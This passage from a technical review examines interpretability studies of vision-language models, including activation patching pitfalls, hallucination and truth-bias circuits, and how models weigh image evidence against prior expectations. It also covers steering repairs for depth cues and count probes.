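A patch can also create a state that never occurs in normal use. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. If the normal states for one class fill a disc of radius r, a patch that combines the horizontal coordinate of one state with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a state r√2 from the centre, outside the disc.

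They found that three common methods produce such states in practice. One adds the average difference between two groups of states, as Nooralahzadeh and colleagues did for steering. In a small network that Grant and colleagues built by hand, adding this difference changed the decision as intended. But for one input, the change came entirely from a unit that stays at zero for every natural input. Someone who saw only the output would think they had found the route the network normally uses.

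Grant and colleagues stress that unnatural states are often harmless, for example when the unnatural part has no effect on later layers. They recommend reporting how far the patched states are from normal ones and repeating the test in different contexts. Copying a whole hidden state from a real run avoids some of the risk, but the copied state may still conflict with the rest of the run it is patched into. For example, the image tokens could encode a blue banana while the question tokens already contain information about a yellow one.

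### The subspace illusion

Researchers often want to replace only the part of a state that encodes colour. They pick a direction v of length 1 and replace the state's component along it:

h′ = h + (v · h(donor) − v · h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching along a direction can change a network's output as intended even when the network doesn't use that direction. Their example is a network with three internal units. For any input x, the first and third units hold x and the second holds zero. The output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x, and the first unit has no connection to it.

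Suppose one run has input 1 and a donor run has input 5, and we patch along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, as if the patch had transferred the donor's input, but the third unit, which normally carries the input to the output, still holds 1. The patch instead used the difference between the runs in the first unit to switch on the second.

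Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, in the task with two names. They trained a direction in one feed-forward layer to make the model choose the wrong name, and patching along it reduced the margin by 46.7% on average. Patching the entire layer, which includes that direction, increased the margin by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the next set of weights ignores, patching along what remained reduced the margin by only 13.5%. The same removal had much less effect on a direction in the hidden state after that layer, where patching reduced the margin by 140.7% before the removal and 127.5% after it.

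In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the check because it also rejects the third unit in the three-unit network, the one Makelov and colleagues regard as correct. Patching that unit gives an output of 5, but only 1.8 after the check removes the ignored part. Wu and colleagues think these cases are facts about how networks arrange information and should not be called illusions. They also note that the 46.7% reduction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they count as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial shift matters because three such components together would change the answer.

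If patching a direction has a large effect but patching the whole layer has none, the direction is poor evidence of what the layer normally does, though Wu and colleagues are right that this check can't settle the matter alone. For diagnosing errors, it seems wise to patch the whole state first and to distrust any direction that has a much larger effect.

Makelov and colleagues also connect their result to an earlier finding that editing a fact in a language model can succeed in layers that don't appear to store it. Here too, a successful change doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

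### Patching false reports of objects

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, applied activation patching to POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is in the picture. They used 1,000 questions for each of five models, choosing absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. They added enough noise to the image tokens to reduce accuracy to chance, then restored one attention or feed-forward step at a time from the run without noise.

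For each component, Liu and colleagues compared the effect on questions the model had answered correctly with the effect on questions where it had wrongly said "yes". Between 26 and 48 components per model showed a clear difference. They assigned those with a larger effect on correct answers to a "visual grounding pathway" and the others to a "hallucination pathway".

Restoring a grounding component moved the margin towards the right answer on questions the model had answered correctly, by an average of 0.13 to 1.59 logits depending on the model. On questions it had answered incorrectly, the margin moved towards the wrong answer, by 0.07 to 1.08 logits. Liu and colleagues conclude that the visual evidence was neither missing nor weak when the model failed, and that the grounding components had come to follow its non-visual output.

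The experiment can't show whether the error comes from perception or reporting, because the "clean" run also gets those questions wrong. Restoring its states brings back its wrong answer, whether the model misread the picture or had the right information and didn't use it. Some reversal was also to be expected from the way the components were chosen. A run that identifies the object correctly would be a better source of states to patch in.

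They then tested the hallucination pathway by scaling down the outputs of its components. Wrong "yes" answers fell by 40% to 76%, and accuracy fell by at most two points. Scaling down randomly chosen components did not help in the three models where they tried it.

These figures look less impressive once we work out what happened to the objects that were present. POPE asks about present and absent objects equally often, so

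share of present objects denied = 2 · (1 − accuracy) − share of absent objects reported

The last column below applies this formula to the published results, assuming the test questions kept the even split. All figures are percentages, given before and after the intervention.

| Model | Absent objects reported | Accuracy | Present objects denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 8.4 → 4.0 | 88.2 → 87.2 | 15.2 → 21.6 |
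| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 5.0 → 3.0 | 88.5 → 88.5 | 18.0 → 20.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 18.4 → 4.4 | 84.8 → 84.6 | 12.0 → 26.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 15.6 → 5.6 | 88.4 → 86.4 | 7.6 → 21.6 |
| InternVL3-14B | 15.5 → 9.0 | 88.0 → 87.8 | 8.5 → 15.4 |

In every model, the intervention raised the share of present objects denied by at least as much as it lowered the share of absent objects reported. It mostly made the models say "no" more often. The components it targeted may favour "yes", but that is weak evidence that they cause the model to disregard the picture. The researchers also report improvements on AMBER, a second benchmark, especially for relations between objects. But they used only AMBER questions whose right answer is "no", so a general shift towards "no" would improve those scores too.

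### Patching agreement with false statements

*Pathological Truth Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Thube, 2025) studied why models agree with statements that the picture contradicts. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "TRUE" to 78% of plainly false statements, such as one that put a couch above a teddy bear. When Thube reversed a spatial statement, for example by changing "left" to "right", the model changed its answer only 1.2% of the time.

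For the patching, Thube paired a run in which LLaVA correctly rejected a false statement with one in which it accepted a false statement about the same image. Copying states from the successful run into the failed one corrected the answer in about 23% of trials. Patching attention steps worked better than patching feed-forward steps, and only a few heads in each layer had much effect. Thube concludes that the failures arise where the model combines text and vision, in "mid-to-late cross-attention layers". But LLaVA has no separate cross-attention layers, and the results point to layers 7 and 8, which are fairly early in a 32-layer model.

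The design also limits what we can conclude from a repair. The prompt puts the image before the statement, so the image tokens' states were identical in both runs. The repairs must have come from later positions, where the model in the successful run was already computing its answer, "FALSE". Since "FALSE" was also the right answer in the failed run, the patch may simply have copied that answer into it. Thube's random-donor control would rule this out only if the donor runs had also produced "FALSE".

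A more informative control would apply the same patch to a run with a true statement. If the answer changed from "TRUE" to "FALSE" there too, the patch would be transferring the answer "FALSE" rather than correcting the error. The successful run also does not show that LLaVA had the information it needed in the failed one, since rejecting a false colour, for example, takes different information from rejecting a false position.

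## What decides between the image and the model's expectation?

A model may call one blue banana yellow and another blue. Vankadaru and DuTell studied what determines whether the answer follows the image or the model's expectation, using eleven open models with eight architectures. One of their pictures shows a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder, where a language model would predict a parrot. LLaVA-NeXT identifies the eagle until the researchers turn it grey. On the implausible scenes of WHOOPS-AHA, the models answered according to the unedited picture 64% to 82% of the time.

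### Clarity and the strength of the expectation

To see what moves these decisions, Vankadaru and DuTell blurred each picture or added noise in steps. They then fitted a logistic regression for each model, with the strength of the language prior as the second factor:

log-odds(image wins) = a · log τ − b · π + c

The clarity τ is 1 for an undamaged picture and falls towards 0 as the damage increases. For a blur of σ pixels, τ is 1 / (1 + σ²). The prior's strength π is measured in logits relative to a typical item. The constant c sets the baseline, and the weights a and b show how much clarity and prior strength matter.

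For LLaVA-1.5, a is 0.31 and b is 0.22. The strongest blur, 8 pixels, makes log τ about −4.2, which lowers the log-odds by 1.3. This would reduce a picture's chance of winning from 73% to 43%. A prior stronger by 3 logits lowers the log-odds by 0.66, which would reduce the same picture's chance from 73% to 59%.

Both weights were clearly above zero in ten of the eleven models, but in Gemma-3 the effect of the prior was uncertain. The two effects also seem to add independently. Letting the effect of blur depend on the prior did not improve the predictions, and where the researchers applied blur at a fixed input size, it made the models less likely to answer according to the image whether the prior was weak or strong.

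However, the two factors together explained only 3% to 10% of the held-out deviance, a measure of how far the predictions miss on new items. One likely reason is that the formula assigns the same clarity to all pictures with the same blur, although one eagle may be large and another half hidden. For three LLaVA models, the researchers tried replacing τ with how much more strongly the encoder CLIP matched that part of the image to "eagle" than to "parrot". This explained at most 7% of the deviance, so most of what determines whether a model follows the picture or its expectation is still unknown.

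The effect of clarity is also easy to miss. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture before encoding it, which removes much of the blur. Blurring the full-size picture gave a clarity weight of only 0.06, compared with 0.31 when the blur was added after shrinking.

To test whether the prior has a causal effect, they added a sentence to the prompts of the three LLaVA models. Adding "This image shows something unusual and unexpected" weakened the prior and raised the image's win rate by 3 to 6 percentage points. Adding a sentence that stated the expected answer cut the win rate from about 74% to between 16% and 19%. This drop was 2.5 to 4.3 times as large as predicted from the change in the prior, so stating the answer evidently does more than strengthen the prior.

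### The object that contradicts the expectation

Most of the pirate picture's influence comes from the one object that contradicts the model's expectation. Blurring only that object lowered the margin by 0.59 to 1.91 logits, depending on the model, while greying an area of the same size elsewhere changed it by at most 0.13. In four models, Vankadaru and DuTell also cut the object out and pasted it back at half its size, which lowered the margin by 0.60 to 1.08 logits.

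Making the object easier to see by sharpening it or raising its contrast did not help the image win in any of the nine models tested, although the researchers had predicted it would. Cropping the picture to the object lowered the image's win rate in eight of the nine, by up to 13 points. But when the rest of the picture was heavily blurred, restoring the object raised the win rate by 10 to 35 points.

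When a model follows its expectation despite a clear picture, a sharper image probably won't correct the error. If the picture is blurred, the same wrong answer may come partly from poor visual information, and restoring the detail may be enough to correct it.

### Where the evidence reaches the answer

Next, Vankadaru and DuTell used activation patching to trace evidence about the object through the network. They took states from a run on a grey copy of the picture and put them into the run on the original, one band of layers at a time, at either the image tokens or the answer position. They then measured how much of the fall in the margin each patch reproduced. The crossing depth is where the answer position begins to account for more of the fall than the image tokens do. The crossing came earliest in Llama-3.2-Vision, 53% of the way through the network, and latest in Fuyu, at 74%.

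These results come from patching single layers of LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers. They are percentages of the fall in the margin.

| Layer | Reproduced at the image tokens | Reproduced at the answer position |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97 | 1 or less |
| 14 | 90 | 4 |
| 18 | 65 | 27 |
| 20 | 45 | 44 |
| 21 | 31 | 59 |
| 24 | 18 | 72 |
| 31 | 0 | 98 |

The crossing depth differs from the logit-lens crossover, the layer where the image's answer overtakes the expected one. In LLaVA-1.5, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that crossover around layer 13 or 14 on average. The table shows that only 3% or 4% of the greying effect has reached the answer position by then. The early lead of "blue" in the logit lens may therefore depend little on the picture, although the two studies used different pictures.

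The crossing depth also depends on the donor run. Vankadaru and DuTell repeated the test in eight models with ViLP, a collection that pairs each question with one picture that fits the expectation and two that contradict it. With the fitting picture as donor, the crossing came later in every model, moving from 53% to 72% in Llama-3.2-Vision. The route also varied between models. Patching the question's words reproduced at most 4% of the effect in Fuyu and 60% in Gemma-3. This variation may help explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether visual information passes through those words.

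When the picture agreed with the expectation, the crossing fell in the same band of layers or the next one in all nine models tested. On the ViLP items where the answer followed the expectation, the picture's influence still reached the answer position, usually a little later than on the items where the answer followed the picture. So in these failed runs, the evidence had not simply remained in the image tokens. But the map shows only shares of an effect, not how strong the evidence was when it arrived.

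### Twenty heads that write the image's answer

An attention step consists of many heads that work in parallel. Ortu and colleagues measured how much each head's output at the answer position raises the logit of the picture's answer relative to that of the expected answer, or the reverse. They called the 20 heads that most favour the picture's answer "counterfactual heads" and the 20 that most favour the expected answer "factual heads". When they repeated the search on recoloured objects, 13 of LLaVA-NeXT's 20 counterfactual heads and 14 of Gemma 3's were selected again. Strengthening the factual heads made the models rely more on stored knowledge.

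Vankadaru and DuTell selected counterfactual heads on half of their items and tested them on the other half. In seven of the eight architectures, replacing the heads' outputs at the answer position with average outputs reversed 4% to 25% of the answers that had followed the image. Replacing random heads from the same layers reversed at most 6.5%. In the remaining architecture, Gemma-3, replacing the chosen heads reversed only 1.8%. At least three quarters of the image-supported answers therefore stayed the same with all twenty heads replaced, so these heads can't be the only way the image determines the answer.

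The researchers also tripled how far each head's output departed from its average. This recovered 12% to 33% of the overridden items in nine models. On ViLP, however, the same change worked better than changing random heads in only five of the nine models, and it lost more of the image-supported answers than the researchers' preset limit allowed.

Only two of the study's 19 pre-specified tests succeeded in every model. Seven failed, seven gave mixed results, and the researchers could not complete three.

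Some of the results also did not carry over to natural photographs. NaturalBench pairs each yes/no question with two photographs that have opposite correct answers, so the answer a model gives without a picture is wrong for one of them. The three LLaVA models were 22 to 37 points less accurate on the photograph that contradicted that answer. But greying the object in question moved the margin about as much as greying everything else. When a direction derived from the text-only answer was added to the hidden states, accuracy rose by 3 to 14 points on the contradicting photographs and fell by 3 to 12 on the others. Without a picture, the models' answers mostly reflect a general tendency to say "yes" or "no", rather than an expectation of a particular object such as a parrot, so the pirate results may not apply to yes/no benchmarks such as POPE.

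### When the question asks for the usual colour

In *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026) kept the picture the same and changed the question. They showed five models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, an object in the wrong colour and asked either what colour it was "here" or what colour it was "usually". The models did well on the first question but answered the second correctly only 18% to 56% of the time, because they often named the colour in the picture, which is the opposite of the blue banana error. For the internal analysis, the researchers kept only the items for which a model answered both questions correctly.

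They copied the state at the answer position from the "here" run into the "usually" run, which pushed the answer towards the colour in the picture. The reverse patch pushed it towards the usual colour. Both eventually changed at least half of the answers, but the first patch did so 3 to 19 layers earlier. Most of the effect built up in a window of layers that began 52% to 76% of the way through the network.

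Only 2.5% to 4.8% of the attention heads had a strong effect. The researchers called those that restored the donor run's answer promoting heads and those that worked against it suppressing heads. Setting the outputs of the promoting heads to zero changed 68% to 96% of the correct answers about the usual colour, but only 0.8% to 7.5% of those about the colour in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that these models report the colour in the picture by default and need a small set of heads to override it with stored knowledge.

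Lietzow and colleagues chose the heads by comparing two runs that differ only in the question, so their method will find heads that respond to the word "usually", whether or not those heads also weigh a picture against an expectation. They acknowledge this problem. When they chose heads by changing the picture and keeping the question fixed, removing those heads changed 1.8% to 40.6% of the answers about the picture. In at least one model, then, the supposed default also depends heavily on particular heads.

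The models' correct answers about the usual colour may also have been only narrowly right, since most models got the majority of these questions wrong. Even moderate damage could then have changed those answers. But removing the suppressing heads changed at most 19.2% of them, so damaging just any influential head was not enough.

Most of the same promoting heads turned up in a repeat with WHOOPS pictures. Removing these heads changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on stored knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. These figures come from only 17 to 33 items per model.

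These promoting heads and the counterfactual heads have different functions, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Removing the heads that promote "eagle" makes "parrot" more likely, and removing the heads that bring in the usual colour makes the displayed colour more likely. But Lietzow and colleagues did not analyse runs in which a model was asked about the picture and wrongly gave the usual colour. Testing whether the heads they identified cause that error would require removing them in those runs and checking whether the answer becomes "blue".

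### Why patching the last token works in one study and not in another

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that patching at the answer position, the last token of the input, had almost no effect. They concluded that this kind of patching fails in vision-language models because the visual information is spread over many image tokens. But in the other two studies, the same kind of patch often changed the answer.

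| Study | Donor run | Layers patched | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nooralahzadeh and colleagues, nine models | Ordinary picture, same question | One layer chosen from the logit crossover | 0–1% |
| Vankadaru and DuTell, LLaVA-1.5 | Picture that fits the expectation, same question | Any band in the first three eighths | 0–1% |
| The same | The same | Fifth eighth | 29% |
| The same | The same | Last eighth | 93% |
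| Vankadaru and DuTell, three LLaVA models | No picture | Layers 16, 20 and 24 | 70–83% |
| Lietzow and colleagues, five models | Same picture, other question | Late layers | At least 50% |

Layer depth explains most of the difference. The ViLP test with LLaVA-1.5 has nearly the same design as the test by Nooralahzadeh and colleagues and gives nearly the same result in the early layers. In later layers, once evidence from the image has reached the answer position, the patch reverses nearly every answer. In LLaVA-1.5, which both groups studied, the logit crossover comes well before that point.

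The near-zero result for Qwen2-VL is harder to explain because its logit crossover comes 71% of the way through the network. In the related Qwen2.5-VL, the answer position accounts for more than half of the greying effect around that depth, so a patch there should have had some effect. The result would make sense if Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched at three quarters of the crossover depth, where they also measured the distances between hidden states, because that is only about 53% of the way through Qwen2-VL.

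The donor run and the question also matter, because the patched run's own image tokens can counteract the patch in later layers. When Lietzow and colleagues changed only the question, both runs had the same picture, so the image tokens didn't support one run's answer over the other's. This effect is probably less important than depth, because a patch from a donor run with no picture reversed 70% to 83% of the image-supported answers even though the original image tokens were still there.

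### Adding up the evidence from a picture and a passage

If a model weighs the picture against other information, its answer should be predictable from the strength of each. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, tested this by pairing pictures with passages that contradicted them. For example, they asked what colour the sky was when the passage described it as grey and the photograph showed it as blue.

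They measured the log-odds of "grey" over "blue" with only the passage (s_T), with only the picture (s_V) and with neither (π₀). The evidence from each source is how far it moves the model from its starting preference:

e_T = s_T − π₀

e_V = s_V − π₀

With both sources present, the prediction is

s = β_T · e_T + β_V · e_V + π₀

The weights β_T and β_V allow for a general bias towards text or pictures. Suppose the model has no starting preference and, before weighting, the passage contributes +4 and the picture −3. If both weights are 1, the total is +1 and the model answers "grey". If the passage's weight is 0.6 instead, the total is −0.6 and the model answers "blue".

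Barua and colleagues fitted the weights to cases where they had damaged at most one of the sources, by blurring the picture or replacing words in the passage. They then used those weights to predict the log-odds for new examples with both sources damaged. For four models, the formula explained 69% to 86% of the variation, while a rule that followed the more confident source explained 45% to 61%. Letting the effect of one source depend on the strength of the other explained almost no additional variation. The same weights also worked when they blacked out parts of the picture and made the passage less relevant.

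The formula separates two reasons why a model might follow the text: the text may supply more evidence, or the model may give text more weight. On undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures, probably because a passage states the answer and a picture has to be interpreted. Qwen3.5 gave text only about 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight it gave pictures but still leaned towards the text on one of the three datasets, so a model can follow the text without disregarding the picture.

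Vankadaru and DuTell saw a similar difference when they replaced each WHOOPS picture with one sentence stating what it showed. The three LLaVA models followed the sentence 95% to 98% of the time and the picture 74% to 76% of the time. As with the leg counts in *Seeing or Knowing?*, this suggests the picture was weaker evidence than the sentence.

Applying the formula directly to the blue banana would not test it, because that case has no passage. With only the picture, the log-odds are the model's actual answer, and e_V is defined as that answer minus the prior, so the formula would fit perfectly whatever the network was doing. A test needs a separate measure of how much the picture contributes, like the CLIP measurement that Vankadaru and DuTell tried without much success. Barua and colleagues leave conflicts with the model's own knowledge to future work.

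### Shifting the balance with examples

Showing a model how to answer can also weaken its expectation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, put solved examples in the prompt before the test question. The tasks were to count an animal's legs, name its colour, identify the shape of a traffic sign, and say which way an object faced or where it was relative to another. The examples had balanced answers and, where possible, equal numbers of ordinary and altered pictures.

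With 16 examples, the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. Wang and colleagues argue that accuracy would have improved equally on both kinds of pictures if the examples had only taught the answer format. But accuracy on the ordinary pictures was already near its maximum, which weakens that argument.

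The leg-counting results suggest that the models weighed the expectation differently. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on altered animals and lost 7.0 on ordinary ones. After seeing several animals with the wrong number of legs, a model might rely less on the usual number, which would help it count a three-legged peacock's legs but sometimes cause errors on a normal one. The sentence announcing an unusual image may have had the same effect.

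The corrected answers are still useful evidence about perception. The vision encoder normally processes each picture separately, so the examples can't have added information about the peacock to its output. When the examples correct an answer, that output must already have contained enough information to get it right. But the image tokens inside the language model come after the examples, so the examples can affect their states. The correction doesn't show that those states would have been equally good without the examples.

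Wang and colleagues also found that part of the model's expectation comes from the image. They used the logit lens and a related method to find image tokens whose states resembled words such as "peacock", and stopped the model from using those tokens when it answered. With no examples in the prompt, this raised Gemma-4 31B's counting accuracy from 40.9% to 58.8%. Blocking the same number of randomly chosen tokens helped less in every task. The phrase "the image against the expectation" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model expects two legs partly as a result of recognising the bird in the image.

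Examples helped less when the model was bad at the task. The gains were smaller for animals with four or five legs than for those with fewer. When the pictures showed 8 to 16 plain shapes, which have no usual number, examples gave no reliable improvement and made some counts less accurate. Those errors probably come from weak counting, which a few examples can't fix.

### If override happens on the ordinary route

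Vankadaru and DuTell conclude that overrides happen on the model's ordinary route for reading images. With or without a conflict, the evidence from the image reaches the answer position at about the same depth, and removing the counterfactual heads lowers the margin by a similar amount. Their conclusion differs from the description "the model saw blue and suppressed it," which suggests that a separate mechanism blocks the picture.

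They also looked for a part of the hidden state that carries only the expectation. In three LLaVA models, they took the 256 directions along which the answer position's states varied most in runs without a picture, and set that part of the state to its average. If these directions carried only the expectation, this should have reversed more overrides than doing the same with directions taken from runs with a picture. In LLaVA-1.5, both sets reversed 23.9% of the overrides, and in the other two models the sets' results didn't clearly differ either. The network apparently doesn't keep the expectation separate from the picture's evidence at this position.

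In an invented example with the blue banana, the margin of "blue" over "yellow" is −5 without a picture. One photograph adds 4, so the margin is −1 and the model answers "yellow". A clearer photograph adds 6, so the margin is 1 and the model answers "blue". The first answer was wrong because the photograph moved the model only most of the way towards "blue", not because something suppressed the blue.

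If the image tokens represented blue correctly, this is still an override by the definition used here. It has no single cause, because either a clearer picture or a weaker expectation would correct the answer. It makes more sense to report how far the picture moved the margin than only whether the model "saw" the colour. A grey copy of the same banana would be a good baseline, since the banana's shape alone may push the model towards "yellow".

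Graded weighing has not yet been shown to explain every override. Clarity and prior strength explain little about individual items, and some of the unexplained failures could involve active suppression. If they do, the picture's contribution to the margin should reach the answer position and then shrink in later layers, more so in failed runs than in successful ones. Testing this would require measuring the contribution in logits at each layer, because the shares in the existing maps can stay the same while the contribution shrinks.

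## Does strengthening the correct information repair the answer?

If a photograph of a blue banana moves the margin towards "blue" but not far enough to change the answer, strengthening the network's internal representation of blue should correct it. Researchers can amplify attention heads or highlight part of the picture, but steering, which adds a chosen vector to the hidden states, gives them the most control over what they strengthen. A successful repair is stronger evidence than a successful probe because it also shows that later layers can respond to the information.

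### How a push can impose an answer

Steering can also produce the right answer in a network that has no information about the picture. Adding enough of the output weights for "blue" to the last hidden state, and subtracting those for "yellow", will make the model answer "blue" whatever the picture shows, even a yellow banana.

How researchers choose the direction of the push matters most. If they push towards "blue" because they know the banana is blue, they supply the answer themselves. They can instead push towards whatever colour a probe reads from the same run. The right answer then has to come from information in the model's own states, and the push will make things worse whenever the probe is wrong.

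Pushing by the same amount in a random direction tests whether any disturbance would have helped, and pushing in the reverse direction should do harm. Repeating the original push at other positions and layers tests whether the location matters. Researchers also have to check whether the push spoils answers that were already right. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, Li and Li (2026) steered language models that had to choose among using a tool, asking for clarification, answering directly and declining. In Phi-3.5, steering produced a net gain of 55 right decisions, while random and reversed directions gained 14. But steering also spoiled 52 of the 93 already-right decisions it was applied to.

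Repeating the intervention with a blank image tests whether the gain depends on the picture. When Liao and colleagues amplified a model's vertical signal, the gain mostly did not depend on the picture.

The size of the push matters too. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tests steering at the size of the natural difference between two matched prompts. If only a much larger push works, the original signal may have had little influence. Grant and colleagues also point out that a push that changes nothing in one set of contexts may alter behaviour in another.

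### Depth against misleading cues

*Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* applies most of these controls to the question of which of two objects is closer to the camera. Closer objects tend to appear lower and larger in a photograph. In the study's photographs, the lower of two clearly separated objects was closer 76.3% of the time, and the larger of two objects with clearly different sizes was closer 58.1% of the time.

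The researchers rendered simple objects in a room and varied two depth cues, an object's apparent size and its height in the picture. They made four sets of 500 scenes. Both cues agreed with true depth in the first set. The closer object looked smaller in the second and was higher in the picture in the third. Neither cue predicted depth in the fourth. All eleven models did much worse when a cue was misleading. Guessing would score 50%, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 94.4% when the cues agreed with depth, 50.2% when size was misleading and 42.8% when height was.

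To read the depth order from inside the network, the researchers averaged the image tokens on each object and took the difference between the two averages, d = c_A − c_B. They fitted a logistic regression to these differences on the fourth set, where the cues were no help. This gave a direction v of length 1 and a readout

z = v · (c_A − c_B)

A positive z means that object A is closer. The sign of z was right in 99.0% of scenes where height was misleading. It was right in at least 98% of the scenes that Qwen3-VL-8B got wrong, according to the formula for a probe's minimum accuracy on a model's errors.

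The readout depended on the picture. When the researchers replaced each picture with a grey one but kept the positions of the objects, the readout's accuracy fell from 99% to 52% on size conflicts and 63% on height conflicts. With a picture from another item, it was 49% on both. On photographs with misleading height, accuracy fell from 82.6% to 40.3% with grey images and to 40% with mismatched ones. It may have fallen below chance because the object positions were still available, and the usual rule that lower objects are closer fails in these photographs.

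Expectations about particular objects can't explain the readout either. The probe was right 84.4% of the time on photographs of object pairs it had not been trained on, almost the same as overall. In the rendered scenes, however, fog varied with depth, so the probe could have worked by comparing how faded the two objects looked. That is still visual information about depth, but it may not be a general representation of which object is closer.

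Probes for the closer object mostly failed at the answer position, but probes for the letter of the correct option reached 91.3% accuracy there on rendered scenes. Depth information therefore seems to reach that position as a choice between "A" and "B". Some of that accuracy may come from questions the model was about to answer correctly.

### Pushing the two objects apart

The repair moves the image tokens of the two objects in opposite directions:

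tokens on object A: h′ = h + α · m · sign(z) · v

tokens on object B: h′ = h − α · m · sign(z) · v

Here m is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α sets the strength. If z favours a mug over a sofa, the mug's tokens move along v and the sofa's tokens move against it. This changes the readout from z to z + 2αm · sign(z), which increases its magnitude and keeps its sign. The researchers used depth labels to fit v and to choose the layer and strength on separate scenes, but not to decide which way to push on a test picture.

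For Qwen3-VL-8B they pushed at layer 7 with α = 1. The table gives its accuracy on the rendered scenes, in per cent.

| Change | Size misleading | Height misleading | Cues agree with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 42.8 | 94.4 |
| Push along v at the two objects | 90.8 | 71.4 | 99.6 |
| Random directions instead of v | 51.6 | 41.5 | 94.6 |
| Push along v at the answer position | 51.0 | 47.6 | 89.8 |
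| Difference between the class averages instead of v | 66.6 | 57.4 | 88.8 |
| No push, but a depth map added to the input | 48.6 | 51.8 | 88.8 |

Reversing the direction had the opposite effect on the answers. The gains therefore depended on both the direction and the place. There were no losses on scenes where the cues agreed with depth. This is good evidence that Qwen3-VL-8B's states contained the right depth order when it answered wrongly, and that its later layers could use it. By the definitions used here, most of these mistakes are reporting errors.

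The repair is weaker evidence that the depth signal had any influence before the researchers strengthened it. With α = 1, the push is as long as an average hidden state, and a push that large could make the model adopt the probe's reading even if the original signal did nothing. In the unedited runs, the model's answer margin varied only weakly with z on rendered scenes but followed it more clearly on photographs, so the signal may matter more in ordinary use than in the scenes where the repair worked best.

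### Other models and real photographs

The effect was much smaller in some models, and on photographs it was sometimes harmful. These are accuracies before and after the push.

| Model | Rendered, height misleading | Rendered, size misleading | Photographs, cues agree | Photographs, height misleading | Photographs, size misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.8 → 71.4 | 50.2 → 90.8 | 89.2 → 87.9 | 75.0 → 80.6 | 77.5 → 78.9 |
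| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 7.4 → 47.0 | 42.0 → 83.6 | 86.2 → 85.2 | 46.5 → 61.8 | 53.1 → 65.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 23.2 → 48.6 | 44.2 → 73.2 | 84.6 → 84.6 | 54.9 → 53.5 | 66.5 → 68.4 |
| InternVL3-38B | 24.2 → 32.2 | 39.0 → 44.8 | 87.5 → 87.5 | 63.2 → 63.2 | 70.8 → 70.8 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 34.0 → 37.6 | 43.2 → 51.8 | 85.2 → 78.4 | 39.6 → 38.2 | 60.3 → 52.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 46.8 → 57.0 | 32.6 → 53.4 | 86.9 → 78.0 | 52.8 → 47.2 | 64.1 → 57.4 |

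On photographs, the push gave Qwen3-VL-8B a net gain of 3 correct answers out of 209 when size was misleading and 8 out of 144 when height was misleading, but a net loss of 4 out of 305 when the cues agreed with depth. Large gains were unlikely, because even if the push always made the model adopt the readout, its accuracy would only match the readout's. That would raise accuracy from 77.5% to about 84% for misleading size and from 75.0% to about 83% for misleading height.

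That doesn't explain the result for Gemma-4-12B. Its readout was also right on 83% of photographs with each kind of conflict, while its answers were right on only 60.3% and 39.6%. Yet the push lowered its accuracy. When the cues agreed with depth, most of the new errors came on photographs where the readout had been right. Evidently the push disturbed something else, or Gemma's later layers don't use the direction v in the expected way. In InternVL3-38B, the push changed no answers on photographs with misleading size, although the readouts were not zero.

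The researchers fitted a new direction to some of the images in CV-Bench, an outside benchmark, but the push still lowered accuracy on depth questions from 95.7% to 93.5% for Qwen3-VL-8B and from 95.5% to 93.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version. When a model is nearly always right, strengthening a slightly less reliable readout introduces more errors than it corrects. Using the push as a practical remedy would require a way to identify which answers should not be changed.

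### Counting shapes

*The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues, 2026) tested two InternVL2 and two Qwen3-VL models on counting. It used four sets of 1,170 pictures, each with one to nine shapes on a white background, and varied whether the shapes in a picture shared a colour or a form. Accuracy ranged from 24% for InternVL2-1B to 92% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

The researchers fitted three kinds of probe at the last position of the prompt. One predicted the true count, another the count the model would give, and the third whether that count would be wrong. Most probe designs predicted the true count with an F1 score above 80%. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms, and is close to accuracy when all the counts are equally common.) The true count became predictable at earlier layers than the model's answer did.

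This suggests that the networks often had the right count and then gave another number. However, the shapes all had a fixed size, so more shapes also meant more coloured area. A probe could learn to convert that area into a number even if the network had not counted the shapes.

El-Shangiti and colleagues then asked whether the true count and the model's answer use the same directions in the hidden state. Each probe has one list of weights per count. From each probe they extracted the k main directions in these lists, put them in the columns of two matrices, U_true and U_answer, and calculated

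similarity = average singular value of U_trueᵀ U_answer

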